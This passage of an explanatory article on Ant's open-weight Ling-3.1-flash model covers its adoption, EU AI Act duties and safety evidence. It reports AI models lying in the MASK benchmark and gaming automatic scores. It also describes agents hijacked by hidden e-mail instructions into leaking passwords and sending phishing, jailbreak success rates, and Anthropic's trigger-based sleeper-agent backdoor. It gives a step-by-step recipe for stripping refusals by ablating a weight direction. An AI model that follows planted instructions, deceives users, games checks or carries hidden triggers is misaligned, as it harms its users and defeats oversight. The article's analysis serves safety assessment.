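In the meantime, Ant has released a smaller relative, Ling-3.2-air, which has 124 billion parameters and also accepts images and video. It published the weights on 24 November under the MIT licence, according to TechNode's *Ant releases Ling-3.2-air multimodal model under MIT license* (2026). Ant reports that this model completes 61 per cent of tasks on AutomationBench-AA, the test of routine processes in business software, up from 15.7 per cent for Ling-3.0-flash-VL. Ant may need longer to prepare the large model, or it may have decided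 to keep its best model for image and video input to itself for a while. Until Ant releases the large model's weights, Ling-3.1-flash is the largest Ling 3 model that an organisation can run on its own servers.

### How many people use it?

The public signs of adoption are few and mostly indirect. On Hugging Face, Ling-3.1-flash had 86 likes around the day of its release, and LingSante-3.1-flash had 316 about a week after its own. The number of people following inclusionAI rose by about a third in the same six weeks, from about 3,230 to 4,280. Likes and follows take almost no effort, though, and they don't show that anyone runs the model.

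Downloads would be a better measure, though an imperfect one, because Hugging Face counts requests for files rather than people, and one company's automated system can download the same model many times. The older Ling-3.0-flash had 12,205 downloads in a month and was used by 13 Spaces (small demonstration apps on Hugging Face), according to a copy of inclusionAI's model card from late August. Ling-3.1-flash will probably attract fewer downloads, because its files take more than an hour to transfer even at one gigabit per second and almost nobody can run it at home.

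Most users will therefore reach the model through a hosting service. OpenRouter offers Ling-3.1-flash, and Computrix offers LingSante-3.1-flash. In October, Ant also made a medical version of the older model, called Ling-3.0-flash-Sante, which Toolome lists separately.

Versions by other developers have attracted much less attention than Ant's own, and the cost of retraining is one likely reason. At Wojdyla's figure of 16 bytes per parameter, training all 560 billion parameters takes about 9 terabytes of memory, equivalent to 64 H200s, before counting any working space. A method called LoRA needs much less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small matrices added to them. A company with one or two large servers could use it to adapt the model to the company's own terminology or style. The MIT licence would let the company keep the result private, in which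 case outsiders could not count it.

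## What is known about its training and its safety?

Ant has published little about how it trained Ling-3.1-flash and apparently nothing about its safety. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published tests of whether the model helps with crimes, deceives users, censors political topics or obeys instructions that an attacker has planted. The closest evidence comes from tests of other Chinese open-weight models, several of which did badly.

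### What Ant has published about the training

inclusionAI's model card has a "Training Content Summary", perhaps because of the European Union's AI Act, but no section on the training method or the hardware. Ant also doesn't appear to have said how many tokens it used.

Ant gave more detail about earlier models. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), Ant's paper on the first Ling models, reports that lower-specification processors cut the computing cost of the main training by about 20 per cent. It also attributes the models' skill with tools to data generated from knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. Ant trained Ling-1T on about 20 trillion tokens. For Ling-2.6-flash, it listed the kinds of text it had added, including web pages, mathematics, code, long documents and examples of agent work.

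Ant also used reinforcement learning to train Ling-3.0-flash on tasks such as fixing a program, in more than 10,000 interactive environments. It probably trained Ling-3.1-flash in a similar way, since the newer model builds on that one. But outsiders can't tell from the earlier models which websites Ling-3.1-flash's training text came from, or how much of that text other companies' models generated.

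### What the EU requires

The AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world who make a general-purpose model available in the EU. Under the European Commission's guidelines, putting the weights on a public download site counts as making it available. Its duties for these developers took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

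Open-source models are exempt from several of the duties, unless they are powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk".

| Duty | Most models | Open-source models | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | yes | no | yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is elsewhere | yes | no | yes |
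| A policy on copyright | yes | yes | yes |
| A public summary of the training content | yes | yes | yes |
| Safety testing, incident reports and security measures | no | no | yes |

The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers have to name the large public datasets they used and list the main websites they copied text from, normally the top 10 per cent by amount of content. They also have to say whether they trained on users' data, name the AI models that generated any synthetic text, and describe how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal material.

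Even in a complete summary, developers don't have to list individual documents or describe how they trained the model, and they give the amount of text only as a range. The highest range is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which almost any large model would reach.

A European company that retrains Ling-3.1-flash usually doesn't take on these duties. Under the guidelines, it becomes the developer of a new model only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If it can't find or estimate that figure, the limit for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10²³ operations. Retraining Ling-3.1-flash would reach that limit at about 220 billion tokens, far more than most companies would use.

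### Did Ant use enough computing to trigger the strictest rules?

The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The usual estimate for the computing is

$$C \approx 6 \times N_{\text{active}} \times D,$$

where $N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With 25 billion active parameters, Ling-3.1-flash reaches the threshold at

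$$D = \frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 25 \times 10^9} \approx 67 \text{ trillion tokens.}$$

| Training tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion (as for Ling-1T) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| 36 trillion (as for Alibaba's Qwen3) | 5.4 × 10²⁴ | 54% |
| 67 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 100% |

Ling-3.1-flash is probably below the threshold, since reaching it would take 67 trillion tokens, nearly twice what Alibaba used for Qwen3 in 2025. This isn't certain, because the total includes more than the main training. The formula also omits the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which add only a few per cent to the work for texts of 8,000 tokens but could double it for texts of 256,000.

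Reinforcement learning is the largest unknown. Each token that the model writes and then learns from takes about eight operations per active parameter, two to write it and six to train on it. If Ant used 36 trillion tokens in the main training, it could put another 23 trillion, an enormous amount, through reinforcement learning before reaching the threshold. The computing used to generate synthetic text can also count, but it matters less. A trillion tokens from a model the size of Ling-1T would add about 1 per cent of the threshold.

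If Ant did pass 10²⁵ operations, it had to notify the Commission within two weeks. It could argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If that argument failed, it would have to test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It would also lose the exemptions for open-source models. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it judges the model to be as capable or as influential as those above it.

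The threshold is a weak measure of danger, because a developer with better methods or a sparser design can build a more capable model with less computing. Even if a model crossed it, the public wouldn't necessarily see any test results, because the developer's duties under the Act are mainly to the authorities.

### Has anyone tested the model's safety?

The model card from inclusionAI has sections on the model's design, its evaluation and how to run it, but none on safety or limitations. The card for the medical version does have sections called "Intended Use" and "Limitations and Responsible Use". 杨's report on the October release covers memory, speed and rankings.

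The four benchmarks that inclusionAI highlights measure ability, not resistance to misuse. The Intelligence Index score of 41 doesn't show how often the model broke a safety rule in AutomationBench-AA.

Ant very probably has safety test results that it hasn't published. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have to assess its safety and register it with the authorities. The national standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and covers 31 kinds of risk, from discrimination to violations of "core socialist values". The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. A model can pass these tests and still be easy to hijack or to trick with a reworded request. Because the rules apply to the service, a company can also meet some of them with filters that aren't included when someone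 downloads the model.

### How other Chinese open-weight models did

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

CAISI tested resistance to misuse by making plainly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

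To test for hijacking, the testers gave an agent an ordinary job and hid hostile instructions in the material it had to read, such as a line in an e-mail telling it to send the user's passwords to a stranger. This can work because a language model receives the user's instructions and the e-mail as one stream of tokens, and only its training teaches it which to obey. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hostile instructions as agents based on leading American models. The R1-0528 agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and gave away login details in the simulation.

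CAISI has a political role. The White House had asked it to look for Chinese state influence in Chinese models, and CAISI's announcement openly promoted American ones. But a gap of 94 to 8 per cent is hard to explain by the choice of questions alone.

A smaller test by the network company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania suggests that the problem isn't specific to China. In January 2025 the researchers tried an automated jailbreak on several models with the same 50 harmful requests from a public benchmark.

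| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, open weights) | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 26% |

The difference between DeepSeek and Meta's model is only two answers out of 50. A developer's effort on safety training seems to matter more than its country.

Chinese law requires political censorship. In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent and Baidu's 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were shorter and less accurate. Ling-3.1-flash probably does some of the same, which matters much more for summarising the news than for rewriting a C library.

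Political training may also have side effects in unrelated work. When the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek R1 to write programs, 19 per cent of them had serious security flaws. When CrowdStrike said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27 per cent did. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accident of the training than sabotage. Ordinary coding benchmarks wouldn't reveal the effect because their tasks don't mention Tibet.

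There is less evidence on deception. In MASK, a 2025 benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a model is first asked a neutral question to establish what it believes, then given a role with a reason to say something else. Contradicting its earlier answer counts as a lie, which separates lying from being wrong. DeepSeek-V3 lied in about half the cases, and GPT-4o nearly as often. It would be more useful to know whether a model that works alone for 20 hours reports its failures honestly, because training with automatic scores can teach a model to pass the check without doing the job.

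These results may not apply to Ling-3.1-flash, which comes from another developer and is more than a year newer than most of the models tested. But they show what to test before giving the model access to e-mail, files or customers. A company can run a basic version of the hijacking test in a day by planting harmless instructions in its own documents and counting how often the agent follows them.

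### What changes when the weights are public

On its own service, Ant can quickly correct the model, block customers who misuse it, and look for patterns in the requests. It can't do any of this for copies that people have downloaded, and it can't recall those copies if someone later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability.

Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's refusals. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this in 2023 to Meta's Llama 2-Chat. They retrained the 70-billion-parameter version on a single GPU for less than 200 dollars, and it then refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests.

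A later method needs no retraining. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the vectors inside each model. To find it, they averaged the vectors for harmful requests and for harmless ones, subtracted the second average from the first, and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction $r$. Each matrix $W$ that writes into the model's vectors then becomes

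$$W' = (I - r r^\top)\, W,$$

so it can no longer write anything along $r$. For example, if $r$ is (0.6, 0.8) and a matrix used to produce the vector (2, 1), it now produces (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $r$. The edited models rarely refused anything and lost little of their ability.

Removing the safeguards from a larger model takes more computing, but not a prohibitive amount. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that it costs a few thousand dollars for a recent Chinese model. At $3 per GPU-hour, $3,000 would rent eight H200s for about five days, and together they have enough memory for Ling-3.1-flash.

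Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data is a sturdier protection. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model still lacked this knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text. But it could still use dangerous information in its prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web. Knowing whether Ant filtered its data this way would help outsiders judge the risk of the published weights more than any count of refusals would.

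How much this matters for Ling-3.1-flash depends on what criminals could do with it that they can't already do with other models they can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is about as large and scored higher on general ability. The committee reports that NIST called a model from the Chinese company Zhipu the most capable open-weight model so far for cyberattacks. Ling-3.1-flash may well be weaker at these, judging by its medical version's low score on command-line tasks. The extra risk from this one release therefore looks small. But the same argument could be used to justify almost every release except the strongest, and the risk from open models as a whole still grows.

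### What users and researchers gain

Public weights made most of the tests above easier. Researchers can examine a model's internal vectors, as Arditi and colleagues did, and repeat each other's experiments on the same version. When a model is served online, its developer can change it without telling anyone, so last month's test results may no longer apply.

Users can also retrain a model to remove behavior they dislike. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity collected about 40,000 prompts on some 300 topics that DeepSeek R1 tended to censor, trained the model to answer them, and published the result. Removing political censorship takes much the same training as removing refusals to help build a bomb, so a developer can't easily allow one and prevent the other.

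For companies, the main benefit of running the model on their own servers is privacy. The weights can't open a connection by themselves, so the risk of a leak lies in the software around them, including the model's loading code and any tools an agent can use. Text that a customer sends to Ant's online service goes to a company that must obey Chinese law. For organisations without their own GPUs, an American or European host is an intermediate option.

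People with a model's weights could easily miss harmful behaviour that its developer had hidden behind a trigger. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. There is no public evidence of such a trigger in any Ling model, but passing ordinary tests doesn't prove that there is none.

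### The House report and the replies to it

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), claims in its headline that China wants to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

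The investigation took seven months. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers, security executives and academics. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen, from Ant's affiliate Alibaba, on infrastructure in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post with details from the report. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day.

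The House Homeland Security Committee accepts that companies have good reason to choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. Its arguments against them apply to Ling-3.1-flash to different degrees.

The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to set up a 5-billion-dollar programme to replace it. They write that replacing a model can take months, and that adapted copies are hard to trace once a company has renamed them and built them into other products. The point about tracing is strong, and the MIT licence makes such copies easy to produce. The comparison is weaker on dependence, because a radio on a mast needs parts and updates from its maker, while a copy of Ling-3.1-flash keeps working without Ant. Serving software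 such as vLLM also runs many models through the same interface, so a company that switches models mostly has to repeat its own training and tests.

Another worry is that developers will tighten their terms once customers depend on their models. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. Either step could hurt companies that count on regular upgrades, though existing copies of Ling-3.1-flash would not be affected.

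The committee also writes that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fake accounts to collect the output of American models and copy their abilities. Anthropic made similar accusations in February 2026 against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, but not Ant. In a properly completed EU summary, Ant would have to name any models whose output it trained on.

On security, the committee cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyberattacks by itself, about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The foreword also describes break-ins at several South Korean banks and other financial firms in late September and early October. According to press reports the committee cites, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. These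 are the report's most serious examples, and they concern what criminals can do with open models. Banning American companies from using Ling for customer service wouldn't stop attackers from using its weights.

Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that none of the three companies immediately responded to a request for comment. Ant doesn't appear to have commented either. According to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026), China's commerce ministry had already answered the charge of copying in July by saying that many American companies had trained models on the output of Chinese ones.

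By September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Two senior House Republicans have also urged President Trump to support low-cost American alternatives, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

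The chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley. These are only recommendations, and American companies may still use Ling-3.1-flash. But a company that sells to the US government or runs a power grid would risk having to replace the model within a few years if it built a product on it now.
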